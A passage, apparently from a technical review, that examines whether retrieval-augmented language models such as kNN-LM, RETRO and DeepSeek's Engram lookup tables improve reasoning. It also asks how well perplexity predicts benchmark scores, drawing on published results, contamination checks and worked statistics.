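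This would also explain why OpenBookQA improved so much more. It is a multiple-choice test of elementary science, so the correct option has to beat only a few others. The network gave the wording of the correct options very low probabilities, so an extra 0.1 is usually enough to put the correct option ahead. In the other two tests, the model writes its own answer, and the correct token has to beat every other token in the vocabulary.

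The test is therefore good evidence that a large fall in perplexity can occur without a matching rise in accuracy. It is weaker evidence about reasoning because the answers could be copied, and the model would probably have copied more of them with a larger weight.

A larger weight would not have helped with the ordinary Wiki datastore. Geng and colleagues searched for the weight that made the correct answers to a few labelled questions most probable. The search started at 0.5 and ended near zero on all three question sets, so the ratio of the datastore's probability to the network's, for the correct tokens, must have averaged about 1 or less. On three tests of whether a review is positive, the best weights were between 0.09 and 0.22, so the datastore did make the correct answers more probable there.

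### Later replications and rebuttals

*Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the nine classification tasks with GPT-2 and a datastore of Wikipedia text. For the smallest GPT-2, the datastore lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 24.89 to 15.62, a much larger reduction than Geng and colleagues obtained. Average accuracy on the nine tasks fell from 67.45 to 67.24 percent, so the small gains did not reappear.

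Cao and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate the neighbour search's predictions, then mixed its output into GPT-2's in the same way. This raised the average to 69.79 percent. Three quarters of the improvement came from CB, the test with 56 examples, where the network got nine more answers right. Without CB, the average gain was 0.6 points.

Their appendix also gives a reason for caution about the scoring method both studies used. When they trained GPT-2 small further on Wikipedia text, its accuracy at sorting questions by topic fell from 49.5 to 24.4 percent under this method, but only from 46.6 to 42.9 percent with ordinary probabilities. Training had made topic words such as "politics" more probable after the neutral prompt, and the method's correction then penalised them. A datastore could have a similar effect, so some of the larger changes in classification scores may come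 from the scoring method.

The strongest challenge to the negative results comes from *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a network with 1 billion parameters to imitate a nearest-neighbour search over Wikipedia, then mixed its predictions into those of Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B. On five sets of questions, scores rose by an average of 12.3 percent for Mistral and 7.8 percent for Llama-2, relative to the models alone. On WebQA, one of the five, the score rose from 29.28 to 37.45 percent. The method also improved scores on HaluEval, a test of hallucination, by 2 to 10 points.

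Mixing at the output can therefore help a model recall facts, at least when researchers replace the raw lookup with a trained network and tune the weight for each task, as Wei and colleagues did. Most of these gains are on questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, so they don't show that the method helps with problems such as those in GSM8K, where the model has to work out the answer. In the invented-village experiment described earlier, a datastore helped GPT-2 ignore an irrelevant detail, which suggests a benefit beyond copying, though on a very simple task.

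In 2026, *Memory Decoder at Scale* enlarged the memory networks to as many as 6.9 billion parameters and trained them on 300 billion tokens. The aim was to expand a model's long-term memory separately from its reasoning.

### Writing longer text

In a perplexity test, a model's mistakes don't affect its later predictions. After each prediction, the evaluator supplies the token that actually came next, so the context is always text that a person wrote. But when a model generates text, a bad token becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

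In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 150, with and without a datastore. They also tested TRIME, a model that learns to use its datastore during training.

| Measure | GPT-2 | With datastore | TRIME | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human text (lower is better) | 14.8 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
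| Similarity to human text (MAUVE) | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Relevance to the opening (RankGen) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| Perplexity of the output under GPT-3 (lower is better) | 13.1 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 24.7 |

The datastores clearly improved only the first measure. They didn't make the names in the generated text more accurate, although one might expect a model that can look up names to invent fewer.

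Three English teachers and editors then compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred GPT-2 alone 51 percent of the time and GPT-2 with the datastore 49 percent. They found 37 percent of the choices difficult, and all three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs. With 135 judgements, the standard error is at least 4 points, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Both systems made serious mistakes, such as describing a person born in 1584 as alive in 1742, which may have hidden smaller differences in quality.

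Wang and colleagues suggest two causes. First, as the previous section described, a few large gains make up for many small losses when perplexity is measured, but perhaps not when the model writes. Second, the search becomes less reliable as the text gets longer, probably because the model's writing increasingly differs from the human text in the datastore and the search finds poorer matches. The datastore's predictions grew uncertain faster than the network's, and the two increasingly disagreed. The researchers chose their interpolation weights for low perplexity, and other weights might work better for writing.

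Liu and colleagues give a similar warning about the ∞-gram, based on preliminary experiments for which they report no figures. They found that adding it to a language model might not help with open-ended writing and could even do harm, because the ∞-gram sometimes predicts a completely irrelevant token and the text then goes off topic. They conclude that the combined model is not ready to replace an ordinary one, despite its much lower perplexity.

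### Following instructions

Nobody appears to have published a test of a kNN-LM or an ∞-gram mixture on IFEval or a similar benchmark, so their effect on instruction following is unknown. Perplexity can't measure that effect, because it measures how well a model predicts a document, and a document that contains a request may not go on to fulfil it. For example, "Describe Paris in three sentences without using any commas" might appear on a worksheet, followed by another exercise. A model that predicts the next exercise would score well on perplexity without following the instruction.

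Even when a document contains a good response, perplexity and IFEval's rule checks reward different things. One comma in a 200-token response breaks a rule against commas, but it adds only one token's loss to the average.

There is some reason to expect a lookup component to hurt instruction following. Suppose the network has learned to obey the rule against commas and gives them a probability of zero, while a datastore of ordinary prose gives them an average of 0.05. If the datastore's weight, λ, is 0.2, each token has a 1 percent chance of being a comma. If the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, a 100-token response has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one comma. The risk is much smaller if the model always picks the most probable token.

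An ∞-gram's predictions would usually not depend on the instruction. When Liu and colleagues matched human-written text against the Pile, the median match was only six tokens long, and a match that short no longer includes the request once a response is under way. A kNN-LM is less limited, because the activations it searches with can reflect a much earlier instruction. It might follow instructions better with a datastore of requests and good responses, but the datastores in these studies contained mostly articles, reviews and textbooks.

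In fine-tuning, better scores on knowledge tests don't guarantee better instruction following. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared several ways of choosing a small, high-quality set of training examples. Training on the selected examples improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on all the examples did better on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

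A single IFEval score can also overstate how reliably a model follows instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on groups of related prompts that differed in wording, task or constraints. The top-ranked model on IFEval fell from 92.1 percent to 71.0 percent on this harder version, and the lowest-ranked model fell from 58.0 percent to 22.2 percent.

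## When does added memory improve problem solving?

Access to stored text can make a language model better at solving problems. In one 2025 study, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics rose from 46.9 to 55.9 percent when researchers placed retrieved passages in front of each problem. By contrast, most of the kNN-LM's reasoning scores fell slightly. The results probably differ because a kNN-LM searches its datastore after the network has finished computing, whereas a network can process a passage in its input or a stored vector added to one of its early layers.

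### Memory mixed into the output

In a kNN-LM, each retrieved neighbour can only add weight to the token that followed it in the stored text. In the earlier question about Copsi, the passage about his move to York doesn't change what the passage about York's rivers contributes, so the lookup can't combine the two facts in a single prediction.

This limit applies to one prediction at a time. When a model writes out its working, each token becomes part of the context, so a datastore might help it write "York" in one sentence, and the network could then use that word to work out which rivers to name. The limit is also weaker if a trained network replaces the raw lookup, as in *MLP Memory*, because that network can learn predictions that no single neighbour supports. Its gains so far, however, have mostly been on factual questions.

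### Passages placed in the context

When a passage is part of the input, the network can compare it with the question and other passages at every layer, or ignore it.

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) tested this with MassiveDS, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other text. For each question, they retrieved three chunks of up to 256 words and put them before five worked examples and the question. Llama-2 7B's score on MMLU rose from 45.8 to 49.3 percent. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose much more, from 64.1 to 77.0 percent.

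On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the 7B model with retrieval beat the 13B model without it, even with a datastore of less than 100 billion tokens. On MMLU, retrieval never made a smaller model outperform a larger one. Finding a fact in a passage evidently takes less ability than using it to answer an exam question. Pythia models scored close to random guessing on MMLU with or without retrieval, even at 12 billion parameters, while the better-trained OLMo models improved with retrieval.

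Shao and colleagues also tried parts of the collection separately, which makes it possible to compare the effects on perplexity and on MMLU:

| Datastore | Perplexity on RedPajama text | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.09 | 45.8 |
| Scientific preprints | 3.87 | 45.6 |
| Code from GitHub | 3.95 | 45.9 |
| Books | 4.01 | 48.3 |
| Wikipedia (2018) | 4.06 | 48.3 |
| All of MassiveDS | 3.50 | 49.3 |

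Preprints lowered perplexity more than books or Wikipedia did, probably because RedPajama itself contains many preprints, but they did not improve the MMLU score. Wikipedia hardly changed perplexity but raised the MMLU score by 2.5 points. Even when retrieval improves both prediction and question answering, the two may benefit most from different texts.

To check for contamination, Shao and colleagues compared their usual filter with no filter and with a strict one that removed any document sharing eight consecutive words with the expected answer or continuation. Stricter filtering made perplexity considerably worse, so overlapping text accounted for much of the perplexity gain, though some of the gain remained. Scores on Natural Questions hardly changed. Shao and colleagues did not report the same comparison for MMLU, and they left mathematical reasoning to future work.

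### Harder problems and a better datastore

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, suspected that earlier datastores lacked the right material. Their datastore, CompactDS, contains 380 billion words. They cut the web pages from 894 billion words to 172 billion, keeping the better-written and more educational ones, and added textbooks, mathematics, academic papers and question-and-answer forums. A fast approximate search found candidate passages, a stronger model re-ranked them, and the top ten went into the language model's input.

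They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, both trained to follow instructions. Besides MMLU, the tests included MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA, 448 graduate-level science questions written to be difficult even for people with web access. The scores are percentages:

| Test | 8B alone | 8B with passages | 70B alone | 70B with passages |
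|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9 | 75.3 | 81.5 | 84.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 32.4 | 61.2 | 57.1 |

(The 70B figures for MMLU and GPQA are weighted averages of the scores by subject.)

The gains on MMLU-Pro are far too large to be sampling error. On the 700 MATH problems the team used, the 8B model's gain is about 3.4 standard errors by the formula in the previous section, and the 70B model's is about 2. The GPQA results are inconclusive. The abstract gives a 14 percent improvement for the 8B model, but the scores in the table show an improvement of 8 percent, or 11 more correct answers, which is less than one standard error. The 70B model's score dropped by only slightly more than one standard error.

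Retrieval also helped QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its score rose from 91.0 to 93.2 percent on 500 MATH problems and from 58.1 to 63.1 percent on the 198 best-checked GPQA questions. These gains are 11 and 10 more correct answers, so they are weak evidence on their own.

To check whether the gains came from passages that contained the test questions, Lyu and colleagues removed any paragraph that shared more than 70 percent of its 13-word sequences with a question. They measured the effect on eight smaller datastores, where filtering slightly lowered the scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro but raised the score on MATH, so copies of the problems can't explain the mathematics gain. Contamination mattered more when they replaced the datastore with Google Search. Removing every paragraph that shared any 13-word sequence with the question then cut the 8B model's gain on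 MMLU-Pro from 6.6 points to 3.0.

A filter based on matching words does not remove other kinds of help. One GPQA question asks what share of the hydrogen atoms in the atmosphere of Sirius are in the second excited state, and the search found a similar solved exercise about the first excited state. The model still had to adapt the method and do the calculation, which counts as problem solving in the sense used here but is much easier than working out the method. Another question asks which use would not suit a hash table, a structure for looking up data by key. One of the retrieved passages stated that hash tables are a poor choice for searching a range of values, which practically supplies the answer. The gains on MMLU-Pro probably come from both kinds of help.

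With a datastore of only mathematical text, the 8B model's MATH score rose from 46.9 to 52.7 percent. Geng and colleagues also used mathematical text but mixed it in at the model's output, and their arithmetic scores fell. This contrast fits the explanation that the effect depends on where the retrieved text enters the model. However, the two studies used different models, texts and tests, and a model trained to follow instructions may be better at using a retrieved passage.

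### Training with retrieval, then switching it off

A network might also learn something lasting from training with retrieved passages. *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) took an ordinary 43-billion-parameter model, already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 billion using the RETRO design. RETRO adds a small network, the encoder, that reads the retrieved passages for the main network. For comparison, the paper also trained a copy of the original model on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval. Retrieval lowered perplexity to about the level of an ordinary model four times as large.

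They then trained both models to follow instructions and tested them on questions about supplied or retrieved passages. They ran the RETRO model once with its encoder and once without:

| Test | Ordinary training | RETRO, encoder on | RETRO, encoder off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| NarrativeQA | 53.9 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| DROP | 51.8 | 54.6 | 54.8 |

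Switching off the encoder did not lower the model's scores. Across eight tests, the model with its encoder off scored on average 7 percent higher, in relative terms, than the ordinary model, so the benefit must have been in the main network's weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with retrieval had taught the network to make better use of information in its context.

All the models still had the relevant passages in their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that the RETRO model would do better without them. The encoder was also off during instruction training, which may have favoured the version without it. Most of the tests involve finding an answer in a text. DROP comes closest to problem solving because its questions require steps such as counting or subtracting numbers in a paragraph. The gain on DROP was 3 points.

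*Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) reports a smaller advantage for a RETRO model over an ordinary model given retrieved passages in its prompt. On Natural Questions, the advantage was 1.5 points before instruction training and 1.4 points after.

### A lookup table inside the network

Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, brings back n-grams in a different form. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a table that stores vectors instead of counts. Vectors are lists of numbers the network can compute with.

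At each position, Engram uses the last two tokens and the last three tokens as search keys. It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space, so "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. If the text so far ends in "Princess of Wales" and each word is a token, the keys are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".

A table with a row for every possible three-token sequence would be impossibly large, so Engram uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a key into a row number. Different keys sometimes get the same row, so Engram puts each key through eight hash functions, each with its own table. Two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in all eight. Engram then joins the 16 vectors it finds into one long vector e.

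The same phrase always retrieves the same vector, even where it is irrelevant or has another meaning. Engram therefore compares the vector with the network's activations h at that position, which already reflect some of the earlier text, and calculates a gate α between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot\text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,W_V e$$

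Here W_K and W_V are learned matrices, d is the length of h, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network adds the memory to its activations through a gate, which opens if the memory fits the context and stays nearly shut if it doesn't. The remaining layers then process the result like any other activations. The formula leaves out a small step that blends in the memories from a few preceding positions.

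The vectors in the table start without useful content. Training adjusts them together with the rest of the network to improve next-token prediction, so nobody fills in the table by hand or by counting.

### The matched comparison

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. To make room for Engram's table of 5.7 billion parameters, they cut the number of selectable experts in each layer from 72 to 55. They also trained a larger version of Engram with a table of 18.5 billion parameters.

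| Measure | No table | 5.7B table | 18.5B table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile (nats) | 1.960 | 1.950 | 1.942 |
| TriviaQA (%) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH, puzzles (%) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| HumanEval, code (%) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K (%) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (%) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

(The abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but these scores differ by 3.0.)

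The model with the smaller table did better on all 27 reported benchmarks. It gained more on BBH than on TriviaQA, although one would expect a lookup table to help most with trivia. Some of the gains are weak evidence. On HumanEval, the model solved about five more problems out of 164, and most of that gain disappeared with the larger table. The GSM8K gain of 2.2 points is only a little over one standard error. The results also come from a single training run of each design, and another run might differ somewhat.

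The table lowered perplexity on the Pile by only about 1 percent. Geng and colleagues' datastore had lowered Llama-2's perplexity on Wikipedia much more, yet the model's GSM8K score fell. The two comparisons have different baselines and test texts, but they show that how much added memory lowers perplexity is a poor guide to whether it helps with reasoning.

When the total number of parameters is fixed, adding memory helps only up to a point. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the memory table took 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are idle on any given token. Beyond that, the loss rose as the table left room for fewer experts.

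### Does lookup free layers for other work?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to the lookup table, which spares the network's early layers some work. An earlier study found that a language model needed about six layers to go from representing "Wales", the country, to representing "Diana, Princess of Wales", the person. If a lookup supplies the meaning of a stock phrase at once, the early layers can do other work, as if the network were deeper.

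Several measurements fit this explanation. Predictions computed from each layer's activations approached the final answer in earlier layers in the Engram models than in the model without a table. Engram's activations at layer 5 were most similar to the other model's at about layer 12. In a 12-layer test model, a single table worked best at layer 2 and became less useful in later layers. These results show that the network reaches its predictions sooner, but they don't establish that it uses the freed layers for reasoning.

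A test on long texts gives stronger evidence of a change in ability, because it compared two models that started with equal loss. The team took an Engram model from slightly earlier in training, when its loss matched that of the finished model without a table, and trained both further on long documents. The Engram model then scored 97.0 percent at finding several requested items in a long text, compared with 84.2 percent for the other model, and 87.2 percent at tracking the values of variables, compared with 77.0 percent. It did no better on a few other tasks. The team argues that lookups handle local phrases and leave attention free for distant text.

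The team also switched off the table in a trained model. The model's TriviaQA score fell to 29 percent of its original value, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 percent of theirs. The table evidently matters a great deal for recalling facts. The experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the model had never trained without the table and removing it suddenly can disrupt all kinds of computation.

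### Later designs and a challenge

In *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan tested a simpler design that averages hashed n-gram vectors into the ordinary token vectors at the network's input, without a gate. This gave a lower loss than using the same number of parameters for more experts, but only if the model already had many experts and the n-gram tables took up no more than about half of all parameters. The benefit grew with the network's width and shrank with its depth. The effect of depth suggests that lookup partly substitutes for layers, but doesn't prove it.

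The Meituan team also found that, in an early version, the output of the first attention layer was about ten times as large as the n-gram signal and obscured it. Scaling up the signal lowered the loss by 0.02 nats. The imbalance may help explain why Cheng and colleagues had seen little benefit from a similar design without a gate. The Meituan team then built LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, more than 30 billion of them in n-gram tables, and reports that it outperformed a mixture-of-experts model of the same size.

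Developers have since added n-gram tables to much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. Its base version matches an earlier DeepSeek model about three times its size in knowledge, reasoning and coding. DeepSeek also redesigned the attention layers and improved the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tables contributed. Alibaba uses hashed n-gram vectors with a similar gate, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The tables may also bring a new risk. *Forking* (2026) studies how models with n-gram memory can suddenly overfit when training repeats the same text.

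*Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that the Engram memory module works by retrieving stored content. It added the module to a network that generates images piece by piece. Every version with Engram produced worse images than a network without it that had the same number of parameters. A table of frozen random numbers worked nearly as well as a learned one, so most of the module's effect came from the extra pathway through the network rather than from the table's learned contents.

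Pictures contain no names or stock phrases, so the result may not apply to language. The collapse on TriviaQA doesn't settle the question either, because disabling the table removes both its contents and the pathway.

### Comparisons that would test the explanation

None of these studies varied only the point at which memory enters. A direct test would compare mixing passages into a network's output with placing the same passages in its context. Each problem would require combining two stored facts, and neither passage would contain the answer. If the explanation is right, the network should solve more of these problems with the passages in its context, even if mixing lowers perplexity more. Both methods should help with problems that need only one stored fact, so those would serve as a control.

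For learned tables, researchers could repeat the experiment that moved Engram from layer to layer and measure performance on reasoning tests as well as the loss. The gain in reasoning should shrink as fewer layers remain to process the memory. Researchers could also train a language model with a frozen random table. If that model reasoned as well as one with a learned table, the improvement would have come mostly from the extra pathway rather than the stored phrases.

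## How well does perplexity predict task scores in ordinary neural models?

A datastore mixed into a model's output can lower perplexity without improving reasoning. Perplexity is a much better guide to ability in ordinary neural models, which have no datastore, but mainly when the models' perplexities differ widely. When their perplexities are similar, the model with the lower one may well score worse on tasks.

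### Thirty-one models and fresh text

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. They collected web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, about 100 million characters or more of each, all recent enough that the models had probably not trained on them. They gave every model the same context length and measured loss in bits per character, which is similar to bits per byte.

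They then ran the models on 12 tests. General-purpose models took all of them, and models specialised in code or mathematics took only the tests in their own field. Across all subjects, the correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93. By subject, the results were:

| Test text | Subject of the tests | Correlation | Typical error of a straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Knowledge and common sense | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
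| Python code | Coding | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics papers | Mathematics | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

Scores on individual tests also followed the trend, with correlations of −0.89 for MMLU and −0.92 for GSM8K. These results are strong evidence of a general link because the models came from at least nine developers and had different designs, tokenizers and training data.

The link between loss and test scores was much weaker when the text did not match the tests, for example when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages. For MMLU, they left out the lettered options and scored the wording of each answer. The correlation weakened markedly when they used the usual lettered format instead. Yi-34B's score rose from 55.0 to 76.4 percent, while Falcon-7B's fell from 41.9 to 27.7 percent. They suspect that some developers had trained their models on multiple-choice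 questions.

The mathematics figures also leave out three Qwen models, which had probably trained on GSM8K and MATH problems. Qwen-72B scored 72.6 percent on GSM8K, while Jamba-52B, with almost the same loss on mathematics papers, scored 48.3 percent. Huang and colleagues had independent evidence for excluding the Qwen models, which predicted even the least predictable words of the problems unusually well. But an evaluator who looked only at perplexity would not have known that these models had probably trained on the problems.

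Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried the same approach on newer code models and at first found no clear correlation, partly because of how the models formatted their answers. On one coding test, StarCoder2-3B gave 136 answers from which the scoring program could not extract any code. Brief training on fewer than 5,000 examples cut that number to one. The researchers gave all their models this training, then tested them on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages.

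With these changes, the correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself, was −0.956. On such a curve, a given fall in loss multiplies the score by a constant factor, so a fall that raises a weak model's score from 10 to 15 percent would raise a stronger model's from 40 to 60 percent. The curve had a fitting error of 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line, although errors in a score and in its logarithm are not strictly comparable. The curve fitted individual tasks, especially code repair, less well than it fitted the average. The two papers differ on the shape of the relationship, which matters for forecasting scores, but both found that lower loss generally went with better performance.

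### A threshold for harder tests

Comparing models from one developer removes many of these complications. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and almost the same architecture. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens of training and ran it on 12 tests.

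Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. The correlation between loss and score was −0.994 on both TriviaQA and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Results from 28 smaller models, trained from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, lay on largely the same curves.

On MMLU and GSM8K, by contrast, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, a perplexity of about 9, and then began to rise. The correlations were correspondingly weaker, at −0.90 for MMLU and −0.87 for GSM8K. Reducing a model's loss from 2.6 to 2.3 would have lowered its perplexity from 13.5 to 10.0 without improving its score on either test. All 28 smaller models remained near chance on both.

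Such a threshold might be an artefact of scoring, because accuracy gives no partial credit. Du and colleagues therefore measured the probability that the models gave to the correct MMLU option, which also began to rise only once loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, improved earlier. But until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score a model would get by giving each of the four options a probability of 0.25.

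The 2.2 threshold applies only to this tokenizer and this mixture of text. Du and colleagues suggest that the threshold depends on the task's difficulty, since scores on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format improved from the start. A model's score depends on its loss on the answer, given the question, while the pretraining loss is an average over every kind of document. The two losses usually fall together, but not necessarily at the same rate.

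### Why the correlation can vanish among similar models

Suppose a score depends partly on loss and partly on other influences, such as the training data or the shape of the network. Let b be the number of points gained for each nat of loss removed, s the standard deviation of the losses in the group of models, and e the standard deviation of the other influences. If those influences are unrelated to loss, the correlation is

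$$r = -\frac{bs}{\sqrt{b^2s^2 + e^2}}$$

The correlation therefore depends on which models the evaluator includes. In the following example, a score rises by 50 points for each nat of loss removed, and the other influences add or subtract 5 points:

| Other influences | Loss, varied models | Score | Loss, similar models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 2.60 | 25 | 2.03 | 53.5 |
| −5 | 2.20 | 35 | 2.02 | 44.0 |
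| −5 | 1.80 | 55 | 2.01 | 44.5 |
| +5 | 1.40 | 85 | 2.00 | 55.0 |

The correlation between loss and score is −0.98 for the varied models and −0.11 for the similar ones, although loss has exactly the same effect on score in both groups. Among the varied models, differences in loss change scores by up to 60 points, far more than other factors do. Among the similar models, they change scores by at most 1.5 points, and the model with the highest loss has the second-best score.

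In the results listed by Huang and colleagues, seven non-Qwen models had losses between 0.416 and 0.431 bits per character on mathematics papers, but their GSM8K scores ranged from 31.7 to 61.4 percent. The correlation between loss and score is −0.92 across all 19 models in the GSM8K comparison, but only −0.30 among these seven, and +0.26 if the lowest-scoring model, Llemma-7B, is left out. For the gap of 0.015 bits per character between the ends of the group, the fitted line predicts a difference of about 6 points, which is less than the 6.8 points by which a typical model's score differs from the line.

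In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) accept that a tiny model is unlikely to beat a very large one, but point out that developers usually choose between models of similar size. They found that choosing by perplexity in such cases can lead to the worse model.

### Equal loss with unequal ability

Tay and colleagues trained many versions of Google's T5 network to fill gaps in web text, then fine-tuned them on tests of language understanding. Perplexity before fine-tuning depended mostly on the number of parameters. Scores after fine-tuning also depended strongly on the network's shape, and deeper, narrower networks tended to do better. SuperGLUE, in the last column, is a collection of language-understanding tests:

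| Network | Parameters | Layers in each half | Perplexity | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 61 million | 6 | 7.55 | 62.9 |
| Large, deepened | 1.1 billion | 36 | 4.78 | 79.3 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 24 | 4.42 | 78.0 |
| XL, deepened | 3.8 billion | 32 | 4.48 | 79.9 |
| XXL | 11.3 billion | 24 | 4.18 | 79.2 |

The deepened Large network had a perplexity 8 percent higher than XL's but beat it on SuperGLUE and the two other benchmarks compared. The deepened XL network roughly matched XXL with a third of the parameters. These score differences are only about a point, so any one of them could be partly chance, but the broad trend from Small to XXL clearly has reversals near the top.

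*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that even models with the same architecture and pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks. Models kept improving on those tasks with further training after their loss had stopped falling, and ordinary training gave better results than an adversarial method that reached the same loss. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with equal loss. The proposed explanation is that many settings of a network's weights give the same loss, and ordinary training tends to reach the ones that transfer better to new tasks.

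These differences were clearest when the loss was close to its minimum. Du and colleagues argue that large language models usually stop training well before that point. They also argue that the finding concerns fine-tuned models, whereas their own tests used only prompting. These points limit how far the finding applies to large models, but the problem remains for anyone who plans to fine-tune one.

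More recently, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found a similar pattern. It varied weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks a network's weights, and then fine-tuned the models on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to be more accurate on these tasks. But in three of the five groups of models, some with lower loss were less accurate, and the weight decay that minimised loss did not always produce the best fine-tuned model.

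Mixture-of-experts models are useful for comparing recall with problem solving, because a developer can add experts, which increases storage, without adding much computation per token. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reports that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) varied the number of parameters and the computation per token. Among models with identical training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned more accurately. Memorisation improved with the total number of parameters, while reasoning was best at an intermediate ratio of training text to parameters.

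Two models can have the same average loss, and so the same perplexity, even if one stores more facts and phrases and the other processes each token more thoroughly. The second would probably be better at problems whose answers are not stored. The effect is too small to break the trend across very different models. Huang and colleagues found that two mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral and Jamba, fell close to their line for coding.

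### Better training data can worsen perplexity

Changing the training data can raise a model's perplexity while improving its task scores. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) used a model with 125 million parameters to measure the perplexity of each document in a training collection, then trained much larger models on half of the documents. The best half to keep was the one with the highest perplexity for the Pile, and the middle half for Dolma, a collection drawn mostly from web pages.

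They tested the models on 33 question-answering tasks and rescaled the scores so that random guessing would get 0 and a perfect model 100:

| Model and collection | Average, all data | Average, selected data | Symbolic problems, all data | Symbolic problems, selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, Pile | 13.7 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 3B, Pile | 18.6 | 20.7 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 1B, Dolma | 13.8 | 15.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
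| 3B, Dolma | 19.2 | 19.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

Selection raised the average task score in every case, and Ankner and colleagues report that models could do better on the tasks even when their perplexity on the test text was significantly higher. A likely reason is that the test text represented the original collection, including the kinds of documents that selection had removed. A model trained on fewer of those documents would predict them less well, even if they were of little use for the tasks.

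The higher averages came mainly from gains in knowledge, common sense and language understanding. Scores on symbolic problem solving fell in all four comparisons. Those scores were all close to what guessing would produce, so the falls are weak evidence of harm, but they give no sign that the models had become better at solving problems.

The choice of test text can also reverse a comparison between two training collections. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and on RedPajama. When they measured loss on web pages, the two groups had the same HellaSwag scores at the same loss. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models scored higher even when their loss was worse. RedPajama contains code, so models trained on it probably predicted code better without gaining common sense.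 On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection seemed better.

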